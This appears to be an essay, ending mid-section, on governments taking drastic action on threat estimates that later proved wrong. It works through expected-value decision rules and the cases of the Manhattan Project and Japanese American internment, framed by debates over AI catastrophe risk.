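# Drastic action taken on urgent threat estimates that proved wrong, and what it implies for AI

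## When a forecast of disaster justifies drastic action

Governments sometimes do things they would rule out in ordinary times, such as interning a minority or starting a war, because officials expect a catastrophe soon and believe that waiting for proof would be fatal. The warning usually comes from someone credible, often with access to secret information, and is based on patchy evidence that may not improve until the disaster arrives.

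In 2002 President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not "wait for the final proof" about Iraq, because it might come as a mushroom cloud. The same year Margot Wallström, then the European Union's environment commissioner, said that nobody who smells smoke waits for the house to burn down. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) quotes them both. Bush and Wallström were appealing to what environmental lawyers call the Precautionary Principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible harm. Strong versions also shift the burden of proof, so that the suspected party has to show that it is harmless. Stern and Wiener observe that the political left tends to accept this reasoning about pollution and reject it about war, while the right does the reverse.

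People now ask this question about artificial intelligence because companies are trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) and then superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Some well-placed researchers, though by no means all, fear disaster soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported in November that Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, had given that estimate for the following year. The proposed remedies are also drastic. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence before "another warning shot", and some proposals go as far as stopping AI development by force.

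### Terms

A threat estimate is a judgment of how likely a danger is, how large it would be and how soon it would come. In the United States, the most formal kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question, including any dissents. A drastic measure is an action that breaks a normal legal, moral or political limit, or is very costly or hard to undo, and that its backers justify by the size of a threat. Legislators sometimes give such a measure a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it.

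A false alarm is a warning of a threat that was not there. A miss is a real threat that people were not warned about or did not believe. Efforts to avoid misses generally produce more false alarms. Threat inflation means presenting a threat as larger, more certain or nearer than the evidence supports, intentionally or not. An estimate can be wrong without being inflated if the evidence misled careful analysts, and an inflated estimate can turn out to be right by luck.

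Officials often use one word for both pre-emptive attacks, which respond to an assault about to begin, and preventive attacks, which respond to a danger expected later. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* describes how the Bush administration, in its September 2002 strategy, stretched the word "preemption" to cover preventive war as well. The difference matters in law. The classic test for striking first comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state who took up the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces had destroyed in 1837. He accepted such an act only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. The force used also had to be limited to that need.

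John Yoo, a law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, proposed a different test. As Stern and Wiener summarise it, a state would weigh the probability and consequences of an attack, the effectiveness of prevention and the costs. This test would allow action long before an attack was imminent, but it would forbid actions whose costs outweighed their expected benefits.

### A rule for weighing the action

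The sum is short. Let p be the probability that the threat is real and L the loss if it is real and nobody acts. Let r be the share of that loss that the action would prevent, and C the cost of the action. On average, acting beats doing nothing if

p × r × L > C

The left side, p × r × L, is the loss the action can be expected to avert. Dividing both sides by r × L shows that the action is justified when p > C / (r × L). If L = 1,000, r = 0.5 and C = 100, the threshold is 100 / 500 = 0.2, so a government should act if it puts the probability of disaster at 30% but not if it puts it at 10%. L and C can be measured in lives or dollars, but they must share a unit, which is difficult when C stands for a broken law or a family in a camp.

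Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, used the same four quantities to work backwards from a budget. They estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Generously assuming that the extra money halved the risk, they calculated how many attacks a year there would have to be, with no defences at all, for the spending to break even. The answer was 30 a year for attacks on the scale of the 2005 London bombings, at $5 billion each, and three every four years for attacks like those of 11 September, at $200 billion each. They concluded that the increase had not paid for itself. But for a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Station in New York, with a loss of $5 trillion, the break-even rate was only about one every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack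 very unlikely, but someone who thinks it sufficiently more likely can use the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion.

The simple rule leaves out the damage that the action itself may do. Stern and Wiener call for weighing the reduction in the target risk, plus any side benefits, against the cost plus any new risks that the action creates. Suppose the action in the worked example has a 5% chance of causing a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent, as a war to stop a nuclear attack might provoke one. The expected cost then rises by 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 to 150, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 150 / 500 = 0.3. If q is the chance that the action backfires in this way, the general condition is p > C / (r × L) + q / r.

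The government could also investigate before deciding. If p = 0.3 and we ignore the action's own risks, acting now brings an expected net gain of 0.3 × 500 − 100 = 50. Suppose a year of inspections would settle whether the threat exists, at negligible cost. The government could then act only if the threat was real and otherwise keep the 100. If the delay cuts the share of the loss that action can prevent from 0.5 to 0.4, waiting brings 0.3 × (400 − 100) = 90 and is the better choice. If the delay cuts that share to 0.2, waiting brings only 30, and the government should act at once. Anyone who says "we cannot wait" is therefore making a claim about how fast r falls, which needs evidence separate from the evidence that the danger exists.

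### When the loss is enormous

Keep r = 0.5 and C = 100, and let L grow. The threshold probability then behaves very differently depending on whether the 5% risk from the action itself is in the sum:

| Loss L | Threshold, own risk left out | Threshold, 5% own risk counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.1002 |

If we ignore the action's own risk, the threshold falls towards zero as L grows. At a loss of a million, two chances in ten thousand are enough to justify acting. A more costly action raises the threshold, but for any p above zero and any action that helps at all, some L is large enough to justify it. People can therefore use an argument from catastrophe to justify almost anything. If we count the action's own risk, the threshold never drops below q / r, here 0.1, however large the disaster.

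The floor on p exists only because the action can cause harm on the same scale as the threat. When the action can do only modest, bounded harm, even a tiny p may justify it. Stern and Wiener give the example of a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year, and they would give that toll extra weight because people mind one mass disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths.

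A cruder version of the argument drops p. In PBS's interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reads out Vice President Dick Cheney's response to a briefing two months after 11 September. If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". The rule above allows for great concern about a 1% risk, but treating that risk as certain multiplies the expected saving by a hundred. In the worked example, a 1% threat gives an expected saving of 0.01 × 500 = 5, far below the cost of 100, whereas the same threat taken as certain gives 500. A review in Commonweal argued that a government that may act on suspicion alone has almost no limit on its power. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the administration plainly did not treat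 every 1% threat as a certainty. Something other than the doctrine must therefore have determined which threats the administration treated that way.

Bureaucracies can also neglect probability in how they score risks. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart 2011) describes a scale on which the US Department of Homeland Security often gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, and then added the two. A vulnerable and important target could qualify for protection even if the chance of an attack was zero. The book also cites the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who objects that worst-case thinking covers only half of a cost-benefit comparison and can therefore support either side of a question. For example, it can support closing a nuclear power plant because it might melt down, or keeping it open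 because the country might otherwise run short of electricity and slide into anarchy.

### Wrong estimates and wrong decisions

A decision can be reasonable on the evidence available at the time even if the estimate behind it later proves wrong. Criminal law has long recognized this distinction. According to *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (Allhoff, 2019), a person may use otherwise criminal force if he reasonably believes it necessary against an imminent and unlawful attack. The test is whether the belief was reasonable, so a reasonable mistake can still excuse him.

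Suppose a government following the decision rule acts whenever p is above 0.2, and its probabilities are accurate. In the cases just above that line, the threat will be absent about four times in five. Most of those actions will look foolish afterwards, even though all of them were sound on the evidence. An absent threat should count heavily against forecasters who said they were sure, but only a little against those who said 20%.

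This defence requires more than sincere belief. It depends on what officials could have checked, whom they declined to hear and whether they passed on their doubts. People who agree that an estimate was false can still disagree about whether it was reasonable. Stern and Wiener report that an internal CIA analysis called the agency's pre-war assessment of Iraqi weapons reasonable on the information available at the time. But the Senate's intelligence committee found that analysts had overstated most of the key judgments in the 2002 NIE or had lacked the reporting to support them.

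Even a correct estimate does not justify every response to it. If the danger is certain but the action would prevent only a twentieth of the loss, the expected benefit in the worked example is 1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is less than the cost of 100. An action can also be unjustified because a milder one would do nearly as well at a lower cost. At p = 0.3, the original measure has an expected net gain of 50, while a measure that prevents 40% of the loss at a cost of 10 has an expected net gain of 110. A panel that advised the United Nations in 2004 addressed the same issues with five criteria for the use of force: the seriousness of the threat, a proper purpose, last resort, proportional means and the balance of consequences. An accurate threat estimate helps only with the first. Many people would add that some acts, such as torture, are wrong whatever the result of the calculation, however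 large L is.

The dispute about imminence also depends on the "last resort" condition. Allhoff wants to drop the imminence requirement, chiefly in domestic law, arguing that if force is the only way to escape an attack, the victim should not have to wait until the attack is about to begin. The UN panel, which was considering states, argued that a danger that is not imminent leaves time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and for reconsidering force later if the Security Council has refused it. Allhoff's reasoning holds if force is truly necessary, but the panel doubted that a state acting alone, on its own reading of a distant threat, can be trusted to know that it is.

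### What to ask of each case

Historical episodes as different as the race against a feared German atomic bomb and the internment of Japanese Americans can be compared by asking five questions. What did officials claim, and on what evidence? Who dissented, and did the decision-makers hear them? What did the government do? When did evidence show that the claim was false? Did the government then stop the measure?

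The claim and its disproof establish whether the estimate was wrong. The evidence and the dissents help show whether acting on it was unreasonable at the time, since acting on a false warning is easier to excuse if every informed person had endorsed it than if the government's own experts had disputed it in writing. The harm depends on what the government did and for how long. The date of disproof is especially important, because a reasonable mistake excuses a measure only until the mistake is discovered, and any harm after that needs another justification.

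## The German bomb that was never built and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a precaution against a German one. For most of the war its scientists believed they were racing Hitler. But by mid-1942 Germany had given up any serious attempt, if it had ever made one, and by November 1944 the Americans had strong evidence of this. The work continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which American intelligence had never regarded as an atomic threat.

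### How the fear arose

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons could split the uranium atom. Physicists quickly saw that if each split released spare neutrons as well as energy, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had applied for a patent on such a reaction in 1934, was by then in New York and feared that Germany would exploit it first. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein, whose name carried more weight, to sign it. In the letter, dated 2 August 1939, they told Roosevelt that a single bomb brought in by boat might destroy a whole port, and that German research was already under way.

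The fear had some evidence behind it. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton (2013) argues that it was reasonable in the summer of 1942, though it looks paranoid now. In 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge had discussed atomic explosives in a scientific journal and then in a newspaper. American scientists who came home from Europe that summer described intensive research in Berlin. Peter Debye, a Dutch Nobel laureate who had run the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics there, reached the United States in January 1940. He said the Germans had forced him out and that practically everyone in the country who knew atomic physics was going in and out of the institute. German armies then captured uranium in Belgium and the world's largest producer of heavy water, which is useful in reactors, in Norway.

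The reputation of German physicists accounted for much of the remaining fear of a German bomb. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had stayed in Germany and was working on uranium. Many of the physicists who raised the alarm were refugees who had trained under German professors and knew how good those professors were.

A discovery in Britain turned the worry into a programme. In March 1940 two of these refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in a few days that a bomb was possible using nearly pure uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. A British committee known as MAUD took up the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The Americans had done little until then. Their first government grant for atomic research was $6,000, and Houghton cites an estimate by General Leslie Groves, who later ran the Manhattan Project,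 that they had spent only about $300,000 by November 1941. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that autumn, and the army took it over in August 1942.

By then some scientists were close to panic. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the atomic research at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about a German bomb project. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues and had started earlier. He was also asking for more resources for his own work, although nothing suggests that he was insincere.

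### What Germany did

Germany did start early. In April 1939 the chemist Paul Harteck told the War Office that fission might yield an explosive far more powerful than any in use, and when war broke out the army's ordnance office took charge of the research. According to the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, Heisenberg's reactor experiments in 1940 were comparable to Enrico Fermi's at Columbia University, so Compton's assumption fitted that year quite well.

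The two efforts then went in opposite directions. In December 1941, as the war in Russia turned against Germany, the German authorities ordered scientists to stop research that would not produce results in time to be used. Early in 1942 the ordnance office gave up the uranium work, and the civilian Reich Research Council took it over. In June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he caused a small sensation by using the word "bomb", because many of the scientists and officials in the room had not known one was possible. Speer understood that production would take at least two years even with maximum support. He backed the V-2 rocket instead and left the physicists with a modest reactor project.

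Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole German nuclear programme. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks and the Manhattan Project about 2 billion dollars, which they reckon were similar burdens on the two economies. Relative to the size of its economy, the United States therefore spent roughly 200 times as much as Germany on its nuclear programme. Heisenberg's last reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1,400 kg of heavy water, whereas the first American heavy-water reactor had needed 6,300 kg. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi had managed in December 1942.

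The Allies also attacked the German work. On 28 February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the heavy water section of the plant at Vemork in Norway, destroying 500 kg of heavy water. Allied bombers also struck the plant. The leader of the raid later said that if it had failed, London might have ended up like Hiroshima. That is very unlikely given Speer's decision eight months before the raid, but the raid's planners did not know of it.

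### Did a German bomb programme ever exist?

Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one and failing. They point to a February 1942 ordnance office report that summarised some 140 secret papers. Its introduction and conclusion praised the prospects of plutonium, a new element that forms inside reactors and can fuel a bomb. But its technical chapters contained no work on plutonium or on how an explosive would function, beyond some early thoughts about a reactor running out of control. Nobody in Germany had done the work that Frisch and Peierls did in a few days, so officials never had a sound basis for approving a bomb project.

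Peierls gave a similar explanation in a passage reprinted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). He wrote that the Germans never carefully estimated the critical size, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and so tended to overestimate how big a weapon had to be.

Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the Germans made more of an effort. Popp and colleagues quote him as saying that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. In his view, the Nazi state never made the industrial push that a bomb required, but the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues agree with him about the state but sharply disagree about the scientists, who published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in open journals during the war, which suggests they had time for other work.

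The argument about the German physicists' motives is older and more bitter. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) held that they had kept up "a quiet consensus" to play down the bomb to avoid having to give one to Hitler. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016), which is friendly to Heisenberg, argues more mildly that he honestly concluded a bomb was feasible but beyond Germany's means in wartime, and was relieved to be spared a moral choice. The museum gives the sabotage theory little weight. After the war the Allies held ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, an English house fitted with hidden microphones. When news of Hiroshima came, Heisenberg said that he did not believe a word of it. His disbelief is easier to explain if he had thought the job too big for anyone than if he had known how to build a bomb and held back.

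These disputes matter less for judging the Allied fear than one might expect. Allied safety depended either on the scruples of a few men in a police state, if the German physicists held back on purpose, or on their continuing to overlook something that two refugees in Birmingham had worked out in days, if they never did the calculation. Nobody in London or Washington could have counted on either in 1941. Popp and colleagues conclude that a German uranium bomb was out of reach, but they allow a small chance that a determined plutonium project, begun by about the middle of 1940, could have produced a few bombs in 1944.

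### What the Allies knew, and when

Groves held that the Americans had to assume Germany's best scientists and engineers were working on a bomb with the full support of their government and industry, "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary", as he later put it. He thought any other assumption would have been dangerous.

In 1942 it was sensible to treat a German bomb programme as certain until someone proved that there wasn't one. The Americans knew almost nothing about German progress, and underestimating it might have lost them the war. But it is hard to prove that an enemy country has no secret project, so under such a rule, evidence against one can pile up for years without changing anything.

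Reassuring evidence did accumulate. Peierls went through the German journals during the first years of the war and found that the familiar physicists were publishing ordinary work. He concluded that there was no crash programme and called his findings reassuring on the whole. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs reviewed the previous six months of papers and again saw little to alarm them. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, wrote to Groves's intelligence chief about an openly published German paper on uranium. Taken at face value, the paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that it might be a deliberate deception.

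By the end of 1943 British intelligence had reached the same view by other means. It had a source in a German scientific publishing house, it could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and it saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. In January 1944 Groves wrote to John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely. But he would not consider the matter settled while reports that Germany had enough uranium remained unexplained. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists knew this as early as the summer of 1943 but made no great effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they heard.

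A change of mind could have made the most difference at this time. Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, had about 5,300 workers in its construction camp in November 1943 and 45,000 people by July 1944. Most of the construction there happened after British intelligence had stopped believing in a German bomb.

American officials did change what they told others about the race with Germany. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few congressmen that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". That June he told some of the same men that there had been a serious race in the early part of the effort, but he did not propose slowing down.

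To Groves's credit, he also looked for the knowledge his rule required. In 1943 the government gave him control of all atomic intelligence, and the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe, searching laboratories and questioning physicists. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, was its scientific head. In late November 1944 the team found papers at the University of Strasbourg showing that the Germans had not got beyond research, and Goudsmit concluded that they had no bomb and were unlikely to have one "in a reasonable time". Groves seems to have kept some doubts until April 1945, when the Allies seized most of Germany's uranium, a few weeks before the surrender.

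Houghton regards this as one of the great successes of American intelligence, and as detective work it was. But there is no sign that anyone had decided beforehand what the government would do if the answer was negative.

### After the premise failed

Some of the people in charge had long been thinking beyond Germany. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the project for the government, discussed where to use the first bomb. According to the minutes that Groves signed, the general view favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. If the bomb failed to go off there, it would sink in deep water, and the committee thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from it. Respect for German physics, which had started the project, was now also a reason to choose another target. Makhijani calls the discussion "surely a blue-sky exercise",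 held when the project was young and D-Day was more than a year off. That is fair, since the committee committed to nothing. But its members were already discussing using the bomb first, against a country that had none, while many scientists thought they were building a deterrent.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was one of those scientists. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. When it became clear toward the end of the year that Germany had abandoned its project, he wrote, "the whole purpose" of his being there had gone. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

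Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos may have had more than one cause. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the authorities pushed him out. Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists on the project, and it suited the head of the British team to remove members who were not British. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in Poland, and he admitted that his account left out personal matters. But he later told interviewers that learning the Germans had stopped work on a bomb settled the question for him, and nobody else at Los Alamos is known to have left for that reason.

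Rotblat wondered why the other scientists stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He judged that only a minority of the scientists worried at all. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* describes the project's pace as "undiminished" even after Hitler's defeat.

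By the end of 1944 the size of the project also counted against stopping. Its workforce had peaked at about 125,000 that summer, and by August 1945 about 485,000 people had worked on it, or one in every 250 Americans. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee cost about $1.2 billion, and Hanford about $390 million. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 there could be "no question but to continue". Money already spent is no reason to spend more. The better argument was that a relatively small further outlay would produce a working weapon while the war with Japan was still going on, but Japan was not the reason the government had started the project.

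Nor did Japan pose an atomic threat. In early 1943 a group of Japanese experts concluded that their country might need ten years or more to build a bomb, and little work followed. The Americans did not know this in detail and had made little effort to find out, because they believed that Japan lacked the raw materials and industry for a bomb and had too few physicists.

The debate in 1945 was about using the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested at a meeting on 31 May that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the bomb would lose its shock value. The group recommended dropping it without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

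On 17 July Szilard, whose letter had helped to start the project, circulated a final appeal. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 colleagues in Chicago wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States that only the threat of a counterattack could prevent, and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to decide in the light of his moral responsibilities. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who has published the petition, infers that the lists were used for retaliation. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

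### Was it reasonable to begin?

On the evidence available in 1942, it is hard to argue that the Manhattan Project was a mistake. Rough numbers are enough to apply the decision rule from the previous section. At its peak the project took about 0.4% of American output in a year. If all three years from August 1942 had cost that much, the total would be 1.2% of one year's output. Suppose that a German bomb would have cost the Allies the equivalent of one year's American output, which seems low for a weapon that might have won Hitler the war, and that an Allied bomb would have cut that loss by half. The project was then worth its cost if the probability of a German bomb was above 0.012 / 0.5, or 2.4%. Hardly any physicist who knew the field in 1942 would have put the probability below that.

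The weak point in the calculation is the assumed half. An Allied bomb could protect the Allies only by deterring Hitler, and if Compton was right that the Germans were a year ahead, it would have arrived too late to deter the first attacks. His estimate therefore gave him a good reason to hurry and strengthened the case for sabotaging the German work, but it also made the project look less valuable as insurance than in a close race.

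The calculation also leaves out the danger that the project itself created. If the project had the same 5% chance of backfiring as in the earlier example, for instance through a later nuclear war, the threshold would rise to 12.4%. The risk feared in 1942 would still exceed that. But in early 1944 both British intelligence and Groves considered a German weapon unlikely, and their estimates might have fallen below the threshold. After Strasbourg, there was almost no German threat left to weigh against the project's danger.

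These calculations are crude, but they support the decision to start the project. Continuing it through 1944 and 1945 needed a separate justification, such as ending the war with Japan or gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. Historians still argue about whether those reasons were good enough, and the answer doesn't depend on the German bomb.

### Did the false alarm bring nuclear weapons forward?

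Haydn Belfield, who draws lessons for AI from the episode, thinks the scientists' mistake mainly hastened the arrival of nuclear weapons, plausibly by a decade. He argues that the United States would not have moved so fast without scientists who believed they were in a race, and that a government at peace would have struggled to justify the expense. No other country was likely to build a bomb quickly either, since the Soviet Union relied on a great deal of help from spies inside the Manhattan Project to test one in 1949. Belfield thinks that if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, the world might have been more willing to control it.

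Some of this is well supported. The sums that Washington spent before 1941 suggest how little a country at peace would do, and the German and Japanese authorities both considered the cost and decided against paying it. It is much less clear that the false estimate, rather than the war, was responsible. Szilard and Einstein raised the alarm in 1939, but Roosevelt's government did very little about it for two years. Houghton quotes two official historians of the American programme who blamed the slow start mainly on the country not yet being at war. That changed in 1941, when the British had shown that a bomb was practicable and the United States was about to enter the war. Even if the Americans had known in the summer of 1942 that Speer had turned the bomb down, they would still have had a feasible weapon of enormous power and a war with Japan to win. They might have built it more slowly,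 or decided, like Speer, that it would come too late.

Fear of a German bomb did the most to speed the work in the years up to 1942, when the fear was well founded or nearly so. In 1944, when it was clearly becoming outdated, it may have helped keep the scientists working, but the first Hanford reactor had already run by the time Goudsmit reached Strasbourg. Announcing then that there was no German bomb would have changed the date of the first test very little unless the government had chosen to stop the project.

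The decade of delay is therefore a guess about a world without the war as much as a world without the mistake, and nobody can test it. A delay of some years seems likely if no government had been fighting for survival when Frisch and Peierls did their calculation. If the war had happened without the fear of a German bomb, the delay might have been anywhere from a few months to many years, depending on how much Roosevelt wanted the weapon for use against Japan.

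## Fear of invasion and sabotage and the internment of Japanese Americans

In 1942 officials in Washington did not know what German uranium laboratories were doing, so they had some excuse for fearing the worst. They knew far more about Japanese Americans, because the FBI and naval intelligence had been watching Japanese communities on the West Coast. Neither agency recommended removing everyone of Japanese descent. The army did so anyway, and the government held about 120,000 people in inland camps, some for more than three years. Roughly two-thirds of them were US citizens. Many historians now call this incarceration, because internment strictly means the detention of enemy aliens.

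In 1980 Congress created the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians to review the decision. Its report, *Personal Justice Denied*, is the fullest official account of how President Roosevelt's government made that decision.

### From Pearl Harbor to Executive Order 9066

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 killed or wounded more than 3,500 Americans. By the end of the month Japanese forces had taken Guam, Wake Island and Hong Kong and driven the American command out of Manila. Many people also believed that fifth columns, hidden sympathisers who help an invader from inside, had opened Norway and western Europe to Hitler, and they expected something similar in California.

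About 112,000 people of Japanese descent lived on the West Coast. The immigrants, called Issei, were aliens because federal law barred them from becoming citizens. Their American-born children, the Nisei, were citizens. The FBI had already listed the aliens it would arrest if war came, including Buddhist clergy and teachers at Japanese-language schools. Within days of the war's start, it had detained 1,291 Japanese, 857 Germans and 147 Italians.

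A false claim by Frank Knox, the navy secretary, then increased the alarm. After flying to Hawaii to find out what had gone wrong, he told the press on 15 December that "the most effective Fifth Column work of the entire war" had taken place there, with the possible exception of Norway. His official report, released the next day, contained nothing about a fifth column and praised Japanese Americans who had manned machine guns against the attackers. West Coast newspapers still ran headlines about treachery, and no senior official promptly corrected him.

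In January, groups that had campaigned against Japanese immigrants for decades took up the story, along with farmers who competed with the immigrants. One growers' association told the *Saturday Evening Post* that the question was "whether the white man lives on the Pacific Coast or the brown man". Politicians and columnists joined in. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the army in the western states, consulted the governor of California and other politicians, and by the end of the month he wanted to remove all enemy aliens and dual citizens.

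The Justice Department resisted mass evacuation, and Attorney General Francis Biddle told Roosevelt on 7 February that there was no reason for it. The department had already barred enemy aliens from more than 130 small zones around airports, dams and power plants. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was also uneasy. He believed that racial characteristics made even citizens of Japanese descent impossible to trust, but he wrote in his diary on 10 February that acting on this would "make a tremendous hole in our constitutional system".

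The next day Stimson telephoned Roosevelt, who told him to go ahead as he thought best. Stimson may still have been considering something narrower than clearing the whole coast. DeWitt's written recommendation did not arrive until 14 February, so the president had agreed to act before the army set out a military case. On 19 February Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone it chose from areas it named. The order did not mention Japanese Americans, but everyone involved knew it was aimed at them.

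DeWitt first asked people to move inland voluntarily. Inland states objected that they had railways and power lines to protect too. The army then ordered families out district by district and sent them first to temporary centres, several at racetracks and fairgrounds, and then to ten camps in remote areas. Many lost their farms and businesses.

### DeWitt's argument from silence

In his recommendation, DeWitt first argued that the West Coast was open to sabotage and to attack by air and sea, and that its supply lines and aircraft factories were vital to the war. His case against Japanese Americans themselves rested mainly on race. He wrote that the Japanese were "an enemy race" and that the "racial strains are undiluted" even in second- and third-generation citizens. He claimed there were indications that they were organised and ready to act, but did not describe them. No one had found any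 sabotage, which DeWitt called "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken".

Others argued the same way. Two days earlier, in *The Fifth Column on the Coast*, Lippmann (1942), perhaps the most respected journalist in the country, had told readers that the lack of sabotage meant the enemy was holding back a well-organised blow. On 21 February Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and later chief justice of the United States, told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". These judgments were not independent. According to Densho Encyclopedia's *The Fifth Column on the Coast*, Lippmann wrote his column after meeting both Warren and DeWitt. The columnist Westbrook Pegler then cited Lippmann. DeWitt's *Final Report* on the removal took its passages on where Japanese Americans lived almost word for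 word from Warren's testimony.

The reasoning is a standard example of a mistake about probability. The psychologist Robyn Dawes used it as one, in a passage that *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) reprints. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a fifth column exists. If it does, it may be lying low, so he gives ten quiet weeks a 50% chance. If it doesn't, ten quiet weeks are almost certain, say 95%. After ten quiet weeks he should put the probability of a fifth column at

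0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.10 / 0.86, or about 12%.

Even if he is certain that plotters would wait, the figure rises only to 0.20 / 0.96, or about 21%. The absence of sabotage can be strong evidence of a plot only if sabotage would be likely without one, which would require loyal people to commit it.

Warren's argument has a more defensible version. Suppose the official allows for three possibilities: an organised plot (10%), scattered disloyal people who would probably have acted on their own by now (30%), and general loyalty (60%). If the scattered group had only a 10% chance of staying quiet, the quiet makes that possibility much less likely, and the probability of an organised plot rises from 10% to about 14%. Warren and DeWitt noticed that the quiet made a plot more likely, but not that it also raised the probability of general loyalty from 60% to 82% and lowered the total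 probability of disloyalty of either kind from 40% to 18%.

DeWitt took the absence of sabotage as a sign of danger, and he would surely have taken an act of sabotage the same way. If both confirm the threat, no observation can count against it. A measure based on that threat could then continue indefinitely, because each month without sabotage would be taken as further evidence that the saboteurs were waiting. General Groves's demand for positive knowledge that Germany had no bomb was hard to meet, but the Alsos mission largely met it, whereas Japanese Americans could not have satisfied DeWitt by anything they did or refrained from doing.

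Warren did offer other evidence. His written statement in *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* included county maps showing Japanese farms near beaches, airfields, railways, power lines and reservoirs. But he counted so many kinds of place as strategic that almost any farming population would have been near some of them. He also said that Japanese farmers in Santa Barbara County lived around the oilfields and bridges of the Santa Maria Valley but not in the equally fertile Santa Ynez Valley, which had no such installations. That does at least compare two areas, but one contrast picked from a whole state proves little. Warren also listed organisations that shared a post-office box. In Sebastopol, one box served a martial arts society he thought dangerous, a Sunday school and a baseball team.

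### What the government already knew

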